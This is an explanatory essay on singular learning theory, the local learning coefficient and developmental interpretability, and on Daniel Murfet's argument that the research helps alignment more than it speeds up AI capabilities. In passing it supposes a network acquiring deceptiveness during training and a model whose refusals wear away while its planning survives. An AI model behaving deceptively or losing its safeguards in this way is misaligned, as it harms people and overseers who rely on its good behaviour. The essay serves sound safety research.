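# How developmental interpretability researchers handle the risk that singular learning theory speeds up AI capabilities

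## Singular learning theory, its main measurement and the worry about faster AI progress

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that deals with models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are such models, and much of textbook statistics does not apply to them. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT with his students and collaborators over roughly two decades. Since 2023, the non-profit Timaeus and its academic allies have used it to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training, an approach they call developmental interpretability. They want to make AI safer. Someone who understands how a network came to behave as it does has a better chance of spotting or preventing a bad trait, but may also be able to train a stronger or cheaper network.

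### Loss, parameters and the posterior

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights). Training changes these numbers a little at a time to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on example data. For example, a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. Researchers picture the loss as a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each parameter and the loss as the height. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, moves downhill on this landscape and estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples.

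Watanabe's theory starts from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to all parameter settings instead of picking one. The initial distribution is called the prior, and the distribution after updating on data is called the posterior. After n examples, the posterior probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss of w on those examples. Because n is in the exponent, small differences in loss soon have a large effect. If two settings have equal prior probability and one has a loss higher by 0.01, the other is about 22,000 times more probable after 1,000 examples.

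How the posterior changes as data accumulate depends on the model. Statisticians call a model regular if it meets two conditions, which *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) sets out. First, no two parameter settings may give the same probability distribution. Second, every small change to the parameters must measurably change the model's predictions (technically, the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite). The posterior of a regular model tightens into a bell curve around the single best setting. A model that fails either condition is singular, and Watanabe lists neural networks, hidden Markov models and mixtures of bell curves as examples.

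Different weights can make a neural network behave in exactly the same way. Many networks contain units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Doubling all the weights going into such a unit and halving the ones coming out leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan (2024), in episode 31 of the interview podcast AXRP, that these symmetries are the boring part, since any network of that design has them. He is more interested in how solutions differ in the freedom their weights have to vary without changing the network's behavior. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value, so a solution that leaves many units unused can vary in many directions. Mathematicians call this freedom degeneracy.

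### The free energy formula

To find how much posterior probability a region of the landscape holds, one adds up (strictly, integrates) the prior times e^(−nL(w)) over the region. Call the total Z. The free energy is F = −log Z, so a region with low free energy has a large share of the posterior. The integral has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, which puts direct computation out of reach. Watanabe proved that for large n it comes close to something much simpler:

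F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the loss at the best point of the region, λ (lambda) is the learning coefficient, which measures how complex the solution there is, and log is the natural logarithm. The term nL penalizes inaccuracy and grows in proportion to n, while the term λ log n penalizes complexity and grows far more slowly.

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978 to choose between models. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller than d/2 and can vary between regions of the landscape. A statistician using regular models has to fit several, such as a straight line and a few curves, to trade accuracy against simplicity. Because λ can vary within a singular model, the same trade-off takes place inside that one model, as Liam Carroll explains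 in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*.

Suppose a network could solve its task in two ways, and the more complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a learning coefficient higher by 5. After n examples, the lower loss gives that solution an advantage of 0.01n, and the higher learning coefficient gives it a penalty of 5 log n. The advantage exceeds the penalty only after about 4,170 examples.

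| Examples (n) | Accuracy gain, 0.01n | Complexity cost, 5 log n | Solution with more posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | simple |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 40.0 | simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | about equal |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | complex |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | complex |

Since free energy is a logarithm, modest gaps in this table stand for very long odds. At 3,000 examples the simple solution holds about 23,000 times as much probability as the complex one. At 5,000 the complex solution holds about 1,700 times as much as the simple one. Nearly all the probability has jumped from one region to another, and SLT researchers call such a jump a phase transition. (Machine learning researchers often use the phrase more loosely, for any sudden change during training.)

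The short formula omits two terms from the full version in Watanabe's review *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), one in log log n and one random. Both are small beside the other terms when n is large, but how large n must be for a given network is a separate question. Murfet conceded to Filan that the neglected terms could in principle hide the predicted jumps even in toy systems. A bigger limitation is that the theorems describe a Bayesian posterior, while developers train networks by SGD, which produces a single parameter setting. The posterior and SGD both depend on the shape of the loss landscape, so a resemblance is plausible. Small experiments have found one, but nobody has proved a general link.

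The learning coefficient also appears in a formula for performance on new data. For a Bayesian learner, the expected loss on unseen examples is about L + λ/n. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ therefore predicts better, and the advantage is largest when data are scarce. AI developers would want to know how to find such solutions.

### The local learning coefficient

In practice, researchers want λ for the particular solution that training reached. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a version for this purpose, called the local learning coefficient (LLC). Near a low point w∗ of the loss landscape, some volume V(ε) of parameter settings keeps the loss at most a small tolerance ε above its value at w∗. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC.

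A model with one parameter, w, illustrates this. If the loss is w², it stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This range has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2, a ratio of ten. At 0.00000001, they are 0.0002 and 0.02, a ratio of a hundred. With a lower exponent, the range of good settings shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the parameters can be specified less precisely. Lau and colleagues explain this in terms of information, with the LLC as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

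With more parameters, the LLC is easiest to find when the loss looks like a sum of squares. Each square adds 1/2, so a ten-parameter model whose loss involves only eight of them has an LLC of 4, while a regular model with ten parameters would have an LLC of 5. The LLC is less obvious for more complicated losses. With two parameters, the loss w₁² + w₂² has an LLC of 1, but the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of 1/4.

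Machine learning researchers had long tried to capture the same idea by measuring how flat the loss landscape is, usually by its curvature at the lowest point. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, argue that this fails for neural networks because their curvature is zero in many directions and so does not distinguish one flat valley from another. For example, losses of w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at the bottom, but their LLCs are 1/4 and 1/6.

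### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

No one can measure volumes in a space with millions of dimensions, so the estimate takes a detour through the free energy formula. Rearranged, the formula gives λ ≈ (F − nL∗)/log n, where L∗ is the loss at w∗. That still requires F. Watanabe had found a way round the integral in 2012. Flatten the posterior by multiplying the exponent by β = 1/log n, so that e^(−nL) becomes e^(−nβL). The average of nL over this flattened posterior then agrees with F in both of its main terms. (Physicists would call β an inverse temperature: a small β lets the parameters roam further from the best setting.) Putting the average in place of F yields the estimator:

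λ ≈ nβ(E[L] − L∗), with β = 1/log n

E[L] is the average loss over samples from the flattened posterior near w∗. The procedure of Lau and colleagues goes like this:

1. Start from the trained parameters w∗ and record their loss, L∗.
2. Take a small step downhill on a random batch of data, as in ordinary training, but add random noise and a weak pull back towards w∗. The noise makes the parameters wander, and the pull keeps them in the neighbourhood.
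3. Repeat many times, discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest. This average is E[L].
4. Subtract L∗ and multiply by nβ.

In an invented case with a million examples, β is about 0.072. If the trained network has a loss of 3.000 and the noise raises the average to 3.001, the estimate is about 72. A network whose loss barely changes when its parameters change slightly gets a low value, which fits the idea of a simple solution. The estimator also gives the correct values in simple cases that can be worked out by hand. For a loss of w², the average loss under the flattened posterior is exactly 1/(2nβ), so the formula returns 1/2. It returns 1/4 for w⁴.

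Each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step, which makes the method practical. Its accuracy is harder to judge, because mathematicians know the true λ for very few networks. Deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together, are an exception, thanks to work by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi. Lau and colleagues recovered the true values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, which surprised Murfet, who had expected the estimates to be hopeless at that size. Networks with ordinary non-linear units have no known true values to check the estimates against. Murfet told Filan that the absolute values for language models are most likely wrong, and that he puts more trust in how the estimate changes during training. Hoogland and van Wingerden also warn that a badly tuned sampler can move to a better solution and produce a negative complexity estimate,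 which is meaningless.

Relative values can still be informative. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum (a setting that carries each step's motion over into the next). In most runs the training loss fell to zero, so the networks could be told apart by their LLC but not by their loss. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower LLC, and the same runs scored higher on test images. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, likewise says that the LLC can distinguish models with similar training losses. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), from Timaeus and the UK government's AI Security Institute, compressed language models from the open Pythia family in several ways and found that LLC-based estimates closely tracked how much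 compression each model could take.

*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* accepts that the sampler measures something, but denies that this is mainly the geometry of a singularity, except in some linear and shallow quadratic models and in models with about 20 parameters. The compression result does not settle the dispute, since a number can track complexity without being Watanabe's λ. The dispute matters less for the question of faster AI progress, because a developer can use a measurement that helps with training whatever its correct interpretation.

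### From Watanabe to Resolution

Watanabe's work was a niche subject for years, even among statisticians. In 2020 Murfet, Susan Wei and colleagues wrote in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that it had had little influence on deep learning theory, and they invited others to take it up. Murfet and Wei were both at Melbourne, and Wei and Murfet's doctoral student Edmund Lau decided to try the noisy sampling method.

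AI safety researchers took up the theory in 2023, at a summit where Watanabe gave the keynote. The summit led to *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), a research agenda that proposed learning how a network works by watching it develop, as embryologists do with animals. The agenda rested on the conjecture that most of the sudden changes researchers see during training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. Hoogland and colleagues hoped that, in the ideal case, people could intervene before a network acquired deceptiveness or another dangerous trait, or stop the training run.

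Timaeus, set up to pursue this programme, announced itself in October 2023 with four people and Jesse Hoogland as executive director. Murfet later gave up a tenured post to become its head of research. By early 2025 Timaeus had a staff of eight and reported that it could apply its sampling methods to models with billions of parameters, often with only a few hundred samples. It described its work as "reading" and "writing". Reading is interpretability, or finding out what structure a network contains, and writing is choosing training data so that the network acquires the desired structure.

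In June 2026 the Timaeus team joined researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team in a new non-profit, Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later Geoffrey Irving announced that it would be called Resolution, because a start-up already had the other name (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, heads the research, and Murfet and Hoogland are among the founders. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to automate much of its research. In an early example of that automation, a Resolution researcher had AI agents write a computer-checked version of resolution of singularities, the theorem of algebraic geometry on which Watanabe's proofs depend (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 478*). It took about a week and an estimated $135,000, and the organisation has already used the result to extend parts of SLT. People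 may therefore learn what the theory can do, for safety or for training, faster than they did in its first twenty years.

### How safety research could make AI stronger

A capabilities externality is a side effect of safety research that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. The term comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which warns that safety projects can speed up the development of dangerous systems. Its examples include work on truthfulness, because a model that gets more facts right is safer in one respect but also more capable. The paper recommends that researchers report effects on capabilities alongside safety results and show that the balance between the two has improved. A more cautious researcher would avoid general capability gains altogether.

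SLT could lead to capability gains in four ways. Explaining why some network designs reach good solutions more easily than others could lead to better architectures. Reliably detecting training stages could help developers see early whether an expensive run is on course. Knowing what triggers each stage could help them design a better curriculum, which is the order in which a network is trained on its data. Predicting how data shape a network's internal structure could help them select better data.

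The theory has advanced further along some of these routes than others. It has little to offer so far on architectures. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the 2023 agenda favourably, wrote that SLT lacks, among other things, an explanation of what distinguishes neural networks from arbitrary singular models, such as why transformers, the design behind today's language models, work so well. Safety researchers want that explanation, and so would anyone trying to design a successor to the transformer.

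The worked example shows why a curriculum could help. By the formula L + λ/n, the complex solution predicts new data better once 5/n falls below 0.01, at 500 examples, but the posterior stays with the simple solution until about 4,170. If real training behaves at all like this, a curriculum that brought the switch forward would produce a better model from the same data. The researchers' own plans come closest to a developer's in data selection, since "writing" is a form of it. *Patterning* (2026) works backwards from a desired structure to the training data that should produce it. It uses the LLC because λ determines which of several equally accurate solutions the posterior favours.

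The worry dates back to the start of the agenda. In a comment on the July 2023 post, Mikhail Samin asked whether the researchers expected to predict phase transitions and, if so, whether that would help advance capabilities. Murfet replied that measures such as λ did seem to show a transition under way earlier than the loss did, but he could not say whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. He did not address capabilities.

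## Daniel Murfet's argument that the research is worth the risk

Murfet discussed the capabilities question elsewhere, most fully in a comment and in the May 2024 interview with Daniel Filan. The comment is on *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to SLT that Jesse Hoogland wrote during a mentorship programme for safety researchers in the winter of 2022. Both times, Murfet concluded that the research was worth the risk, based on a guess about how far AI developers can get without any theory.

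### What a theory of scaling laws would give each side

Hoogland ended his introduction by hoping that SLT would one day predict scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it. Researchers found these laws by training models of many sizes and measuring how the loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power. One reader asked why a safety researcher would want to predict that curve, since that seemed mostly to promote capabilities. Hoogland granted that this was his own biggest doubt about the agenda, but thought the benefit of understanding networks far outweighed the benefit to people trying to improve them.

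Further down the thread, someone quotes Murfet's answer as his personal view. He says SLT is not yet a theory of deep learning and may never become one. If it does, he finds it plausible that it could explain scaling laws from first principles. It might also explain abilities that emerge as models grow, such as in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. He expects that such an explanation could help both capabilities and safety research.

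He sees two possible gains for capabilities. Developers might learn to give small systems the abilities that usually come with large ones. Some experiments had already suggested that certain kinds of training data lead to in-context learning, and anyone who knew why could try to produce it with fewer resources. Developers might also raise the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows.

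A small change in that exponent makes a large difference to how much compute a developer needs. If the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −α, cutting the loss to a fraction r of its present value requires multiplying compute by (1/r)^(1/α). The exponents in this table are invented.

| Cut in loss | Compute needed at α = 0.05 | Compute needed at α = 0.06 | Saving from the higher exponent |
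|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 times | 5.8 times | 1.4-fold |
| 25% | 315 times | 121 times | 2.6-fold |
| 50% | about 1,050,000 times | about 104,000 times | 10-fold |

A faster chip saves the same proportion at every scale. A higher exponent saves more the further a developer scales up, so it would be worth most to the companies with the largest training runs. (Real curves also flatten out towards a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the formula applies only to the loss above that floor.)

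Murfet suspected that phases and phase transitions cause scaling laws, which would explain why a theory of Bayesian learning bears on the exponent. An invented model shows how they could. According to the free energy formula, a network learning from n examples takes on an extra piece of structure once n times the drop in loss exceeds the increase in the complexity term. The model treats that increase as constant, ignoring a slowly growing logarithm. It also assumes that the data contain a long list of patterns, where learning the k-th one lowers the loss by k^(−1.5). A pattern that lowers the loss half as much takes about twice as many examples to learn, so the number of examples needed to reach the k-th pattern grows as k^1.5. The patterns still unlearned then add up to about 2k^(−0.5). The loss therefore falls as n^(−1/3), so eight times the data halves it. The loss drops suddenly when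 the network learns each pattern, but thousands of small drops look like a smooth curve.

If the value of the patterns fell off faster, as k^(−2), the exponent would be 1/2 and four times the data would be enough. So in this model the exponent depends on the make-up of the data, and a developer who knew this would start changing the data.

Murfet begins his case for safety by saying that it is hard to align an AI system, or make it pursue what people intend, without understanding it. He argues that the features of intelligence that matter for alignment may be universal, meaning that they arise for fundamental reasons in any sufficiently intelligent system. If so, people can study them in today's models with some assurance that the findings will hold in larger ones. If not, people have to get lucky with each system and stay lucky as the systems grow. He compares SLT with research on ideal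 reasoners such as logical inductors, which are mathematically defined reasoners that assign sensible probabilities to statements they have not yet proved.

Scaling laws matter to this case only if transitions cause them. If they do, a theory of scaling would also describe the structures that form at each transition, which Murfet thinks may include concepts. Understanding very advanced systems may require a general theory of how a learning machine forms abstractions. He and his colleagues were looking for such a theory in the links between resolution of singularities and renormalisation, a method physicists use to describe a system at increasingly coarse scales. He wrote that, at best, the work would provide a framework for the findings of more empirical interpretability research.

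On scaling laws, the comment makes a stronger case that the research would help capabilities than that it would help safety. Developers already measure the loss and pay to lower it, so they would immediately know how to use a better exponent. The safety benefit depends on several steps that nobody has completed: transitions have to cause the scaling laws, the resulting structures have to correspond to concepts, and someone has to turn a theory of abstraction into a way of checking or changing a model. Murfet still favours the research because he doubts that developers need the help.

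He explains this with steam engines. Engineers built them without thermodynamics, but the theory let them go further once the machines had become too big and complex for tinkering. He thinks rockets probably do require thermodynamics. The question is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is more like a steam train or a rocket. Murfet wrote that if engineering alone will plateau before AGI, theoretical research is probably bad in expected value. If engineering alone will get there, the research may be a risk people have to take. He thought people seemed to know enough to build AGI but did not know enough to align it.

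Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, used the same history for a different purpose. He argued that engineers needed a science of steam engines to prevent disasters, and that AI needs a science too. The problem with the analogy is that both uses are fair, since someone who understands why boilers burst can build a safer boiler or run one at a higher pressure.

### The argument by premises

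Filan put the objection to Murfet in a general form. A better theory of deep learning would be useful for all sorts of things, perhaps as useful for causing a catastrophe as for preventing one, so people who want to prevent it should stay away. Murfet's reply, spread over several turns of the conversation, comes to this:

1. Progress in capabilities has needed almost no theory.
2. Alignment is a different kind of problem, and it may need theory.
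3. Theoretical research therefore does more for alignment than for capabilities.
4. The balance could change if capabilities reach a plateau that only theory can break.

Murfet has worked in deep areas of mathematics and with physicists, and he finds no theory in deep learning as deep as that behind major advances in those fields. He said that many clever people contributed, but that deep learning worked mainly because it was easy. Large learning machines "want to work", in his words, if people do relatively sensible things with them. On this view, a theorist who avoids deep learning does little to slow its progress.

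Murfet also thinks this easy success misleads researchers. Having solved one hard-looking problem by trying things out, they may assume that they can solve alignment the same way. Filan doubted this, because he thought the idea that machines just want to learn was common among deep learning researchers themselves. He suggested that those who are optimistic about aligning models with existing methods mostly believe that the key to alignment is already in the data, and don't especially trust their own cleverness. If they are right, alignment may be easy for the same reason that capabilities were, and Murfet's second premise would be doubtful.

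Murfet gave less evidence for that premise than for the first. He said that alignment had not so far benefited tremendously from empirical work, but added that the big laboratories believe in such work and that he did not know that they were wrong. He said there were good reasons from statistics to think the two problems are different, but did not explain them at that point. Earlier in the interview, though, he had described two ways a theory might help alignment.

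One concerns the fear that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Murfet associates this view of why alignment is hard with the safety researcher Nate Soares. For example, a model might learn both to plan and to refuse harmful requests. If further training on different data wears away the refusals but leaves the planning intact, the model becomes more dangerous without anyone intending it. To predict this, a researcher would have to know which structures in the network are deep and which are fragile. Murfet hopes to find quantities, related to the LLC, that measure how well each structure survives a change in the data. No such quantities existed at the time, and he admitted that it was hard to say exactly how they would help.

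The other concerns arguments about what kind of solution training prefers. The safety researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger had reasoned about this using a related theory, in which the preferred program is the one with the shortest description, and some of the consequences looked worrying. Murfet answered that a Bayesian posterior prefers degenerate solutions and does not in general prefer short descriptions. A degenerate solution can be longer if the extra length makes it robust. He said that short instructions are useless if they are too fragile for anyone to carry out reliably. He has made this precise for Turing machines (idealised computers that follow a written code), where some preference for error-tolerant codes provably exists.

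Murfet acknowledged that the idea that neural networks share that preference is speculative. He pointed to backup heads, components of a language model that take over when another component fails. He also wondered whether an AI agent with such a bias might prefer to make its surroundings safe for its own mistakes. This work could correct a safety argument, and it has no obvious use to a developer. The worry about capabilities therefore applies less to it than to a theory of scaling laws, even though both belong to SLT.

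Murfet's third step does not strictly follow from the first two. AI capabilities can advance without theory and still benefit from it, as steam engines did, and alignment might need a theory that SLT never supplies. He accepts the third step partly because of how he thinks about regret. He told Filan that it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face catastrophe and then learn that a fairly small number of people, thinking hard for a few years, could have averted it. Nobody knows that this isn't our situation, so he would go ahead unless someone gave him a very strong argument that trying is dangerous.

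That argument puts the burden of proof on the critics, but Murfet said he was very uncertain how to calculate the trade-off and had no very systematic way of dealing with it. He had discussed it with his colleagues at Timaeus, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, and junior staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its pessimism about alignment. He and his colleagues gave priority to research directions that seemed to favour alignment, though he did not name the ones they avoided.

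Murfet also conceded that his answer might look foolish within six months if some new direction opened up. Experiments, he said, yield results roughly in proportion to the effort put into them, while theory advances in jumps, when someone solves a problem and many things become clear at once. A record of harmless results is therefore less reassuring than it would be in other fields. If nineteen out of twenty theoretical results did nothing for capabilities and the twentieth raised the scaling exponent, a team that had published ten harmless results would have learned very little about whether the eleventh would be harmless.

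### Filan's four cases

Filan suggested the tidier approach of asking separately whether a lack of theory is blocking alignment and whether it is blocking capabilities, which gives four combinations. Murfet called Filan's approach a nice way of putting it. The dates in the table are invented and are given as years from now until each thing happens, first without new theory and then with it.

| What needs theory | Filan's conclusion | Dangerous AI arrives | Alignment is ready |
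|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | Pursue theory | 10, or 9 with theory | never, or 8 with theory |
| Capabilities only | Avoid theory | never, or 10 with theory | 14, or 12 with theory |
| Both | Compare the rates | never, or 10 with theory | never, or 12 with theory |
| Neither | Compare the rates | 10, or 9 with theory | 14, or 12 with theory |

If only alignment needs theory, the research is worth doing even if it brings dangerous AI forward by a year, because alignment would succeed with it and certainly fail without it. But the research creates a danger that would never have existed if only capabilities need theory. Filan joked that in that case one would want to erase linear algebra from human knowledge.

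If dangerous AI and alignment both need theory, the outcome depends on which comes first. With the dates in the table, theoretical research leads to dangerous AI two years before it solves alignment. If alignment took 8 years with theory instead of 12, the same research would solve it in time. Holding back the research is a real option in this case, but it works only as long as everybody does it.

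If neither alignment nor capabilities needs theory, the stakes are smaller. Murfet compares a project's contribution to alignment with its contribution to capabilities, as a ratio. In the last row, theory saves two years on alignment and one on capabilities, a ratio of two to one in favour of safety. Alignment still comes three years too late, and people have one year less to address the danger in other ways, such as passing laws. The outcome can therefore be bad even when the ratio is favourable, if the ratio is too small to close the gap.

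Murfet tentatively placed the world in the first row. His colleagues' later writing fits that row less well. Hoogland's *SLT for AI Safety* (2025) begins by claiming that the methods used to align models are now essentially the same as those used to make them more capable. Both rest on deep learning and differ mainly in the choice of training data. Hoogland drew on *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper that Murfet helped write. It argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data and that alignment needs new theoretical paradigms.

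In *Embryology of AI*, an interview with Murfet and Hoogland, Labenz says SLT's core premise is that the training data determine the geometry of the loss landscape. If developers shape both alignment and capabilities through data, a theory of how data affect a network applies to both. That suggests one of the bottom two rows, where the outcome depends on the rates.

The two positions can be reconciled, because alignment may need theory even if its methods are identical to those of capabilities work. A developer who wants a more capable model can try a new mixture of data, run the tests and keep whatever scores best. But someone who wants an aligned model has to know how it will behave in situations that no test covers, and trial and error can't show that. This is probably the best defence of Murfet's claim that the problems differ in kind, though a developer could still use the theory to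 skip some of the trials.

### Has progress reached a plateau?

Murfet said that he and his colleagues would have to reevaluate the trade-off if capabilities hit a plateau and theoretical progress seemed likely to be critical for breaking it. In his view, SLT would do harm mainly if a better theory of learning machines helped stuck developers design better architectures. He also told Filan that he would turn against his view of theory altogether if empirical methods made real inroads on the core problems of alignment while capabilities seemed blocked. In his earlier comment, he had called theory probably bad in expected value in a world with a plateau, but in the 2024 interview he called that case "more mixed".

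Murfet brought up the plateau while explaining that he and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who co-wrote the 2023 agenda, differ a little on the question, but he did not say how. The most likely reading is that Gietelink Oldenziel takes a plateau more seriously, since a participant in a later forum discussion credited him with predicting a slowdown in what developers could gain by scaling up data alone. Someone can expect a plateau without giving up on theory. If they also think alignment is blocked, they are in the third row of the table, where the answer depends on which problem is solved first.

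The first test came within months, when progress in chatbots seemed to slow later in 2024 and some people concluded that scaling had stopped producing gains. Then developers had success with a different approach, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They used it to teach language models to reason at length before answering. About a year later, such models could beat people with doctorates on difficult scientific questions and match experts on programming tasks that take about an hour, whereas the best models in 2020 could manage software tasks of a few seconds.

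Developers also found that they could get better answers by letting a model compute for longer. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, using about a hundred times as much compute per question typically raised a model's score from around 20% to around 80%, though scores levelled off sooner for some combinations of model and test. These advances came from trying things at scale rather than from a mathematical theory of learning, as we would expect if Murfet's first premise is right.

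Progress has continued since. By December 2026 the strongest models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Google DeepMind has given two accounts of its recent gains, and neither involves deep theory. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that the company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more compute and more organisational investment. The News International (November 2026), in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor.

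So the condition for a rethink has not been met, and Murfet's 2024 bet on capabilities looks good. His other premise, that alignment needs theory, has not had a similar test. Methods for aligning and monitoring models remain imperfect, but we would expect that whether alignment needs theory or just more time and money.

The plateau condition has two weaknesses as a safeguard. First, it is hard to apply as events unfold. Someone watching for a plateau in late 2024 could reasonably have announced one just as the next advance was starting. Murfet did not say how to measure progress, how long a plateau must last or who would decide. Second, a team that notices a plateau can stop its research but cannot take back what it has published, and developers who are stuck will read the old papers. A theorist who took the danger seriously would therefore have to ask before each publication how useful the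 result would be if progress stopped the following year.

### When theory becomes cheap

When Murfet made his argument, very few people could do this kind of mathematics. He told Filan that the people with a strong background in geometry working on SLT were basically himself, the mathematician Simon Pepin Lehalleur and one doctoral student, Zhongtian Chen. Even using the existing tools correctly took expertise. For example, researchers who estimate the LLC may want to flatten the posterior by a different amount than the standard formula prescribes. Theory justifies doing this, but only a small group could check the reasoning.

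The shortage held back safety work, and it must have held back commercial use of the theory too. A company that wanted to know whether SLT could improve its training runs would have had to hire from a tiny pool, for an uncertain return, when it could buy more chips instead. That may be part of why capabilities have needed so little theory. What developers did over the past decade, when scaling worked and theory was hard to get, is therefore weaker evidence of what they will do when theory is easier to get.

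AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. AI agents working for Resolution wrote a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, a theorem SLT relies on, for about $135,000. Checking a known theorem is easier than working out why transformers obey scaling laws, and proofs alone will not close the gap between the Bayesian posterior and the way developers actually train networks. But $135,000 is tiny beside the cost of training a leading model, so a developer could have reason to look into the theory before its progress stalls, just in the hope of saving a few per cent on its next training run. Anyone watching for the plateau in Murfet's condition would miss that.

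Safety researchers also benefit when AI makes mathematics easier to do. Murfet had imagined a modest number of people thinking hard for a few years, and AI agents could do much of that thinking. Who benefits more will depend partly on access, where large developers have the advantage because they have the most compute and unreleased models stronger than the public ones. It will also depend on how easily each side can specify what an AI agent should look for. A developer can ask for a lower loss with the same compute and check the result automatically. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model's good behaviour is deep or fragile must first find a way to measure it, and in 2024 Murfet said SLT could not yet do this.

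## Detecting stages of training with the local learning coefficient

In July 2023, Mikhail Samin asked Hoogland and colleagues whether predicting phase transitions would help to advance capabilities, and gave grokking as an example. A network that groks first memorises its training examples and then, often much later, abruptly starts to get new ones right. Samin asked whether the researchers expected to look at a network and see the algorithm that it would grok later.

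Murfet's reply was about detection and did not address capabilities. He remarked that the learning coefficient seemed to move before the loss did. He also guessed that the information a researcher needs to understand a structure is present at the transition itself, so nobody would have to rewind training and watch the structure form step by step.

His guess is good news for interpretability, because a researcher who wants to understand a structure can wait until it exists. A developer would benefit more from predicting a transition, and still more from being able to cause it. Detecting a transition under way, predicting one before it starts and controlling whether it happens are different abilities, and the experiments since 2023 support them to very different degrees.

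### A network small enough to check by hand

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 18 parameters. It takes six numbers, compresses them into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Its weights assign each input an arrow in the plane, and in many of its solutions the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves out one input, while a hexagon represents all six, with a lower loss (0.048 against 0.069) and a higher LLC (8.5 against 7).

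The researchers used the free energy formula to predict that the Bayesian posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 training examples. When they sampled from the posterior for data sets of different sizes, the switch took place between 600 and 700. This confirmed the prediction, but the prediction concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, and the researchers knew both solutions beforehand.

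Chen and colleagues also trained the network in the ordinary way, in one experiment from 400 different starting points. The loss stayed level for long stretches, at values they had calculated for particular solutions, and dropped suddenly in between. Each drop came with a rise in the estimated LLC. However, the switch from pentagon to hexagon never appeared. They point out that two solutions may lie too far apart or have a high barrier between them, or the switch may be very unlikely at any given step.

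They therefore proposed only that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior, not the reverse. Their analysis didn't settle whether two of the observed transitions have such a counterpart. If they are right, a developer could use the theory to list transitions that training might go through, but not to predict which will happen or when.

### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the resulting curve and put a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. To test whether the boundaries were meaningful, they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

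| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | To predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | To use the position of tokens and predict common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | To look back at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | To continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | Nothing that the researchers could identify |

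The ability to continue a pattern depends on induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. They account for much of a small model's in-context learning, so the LLC had detected an important change. Training runs with different random starting points had similar stage boundaries.

This is good evidence that the stages can be detected, though with hindsight. A boundary is where the curve levels off before changing again, so the researchers needed the later part of the curve to place it.

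The researchers did find one early sign of the kind Samin had in mind. During the second stage, the components that would later form the induction circuit began passing information to each other before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in what those components attended to. But they saw this with a score designed for such circuits, not with the LLC, and they already knew which components to watch.

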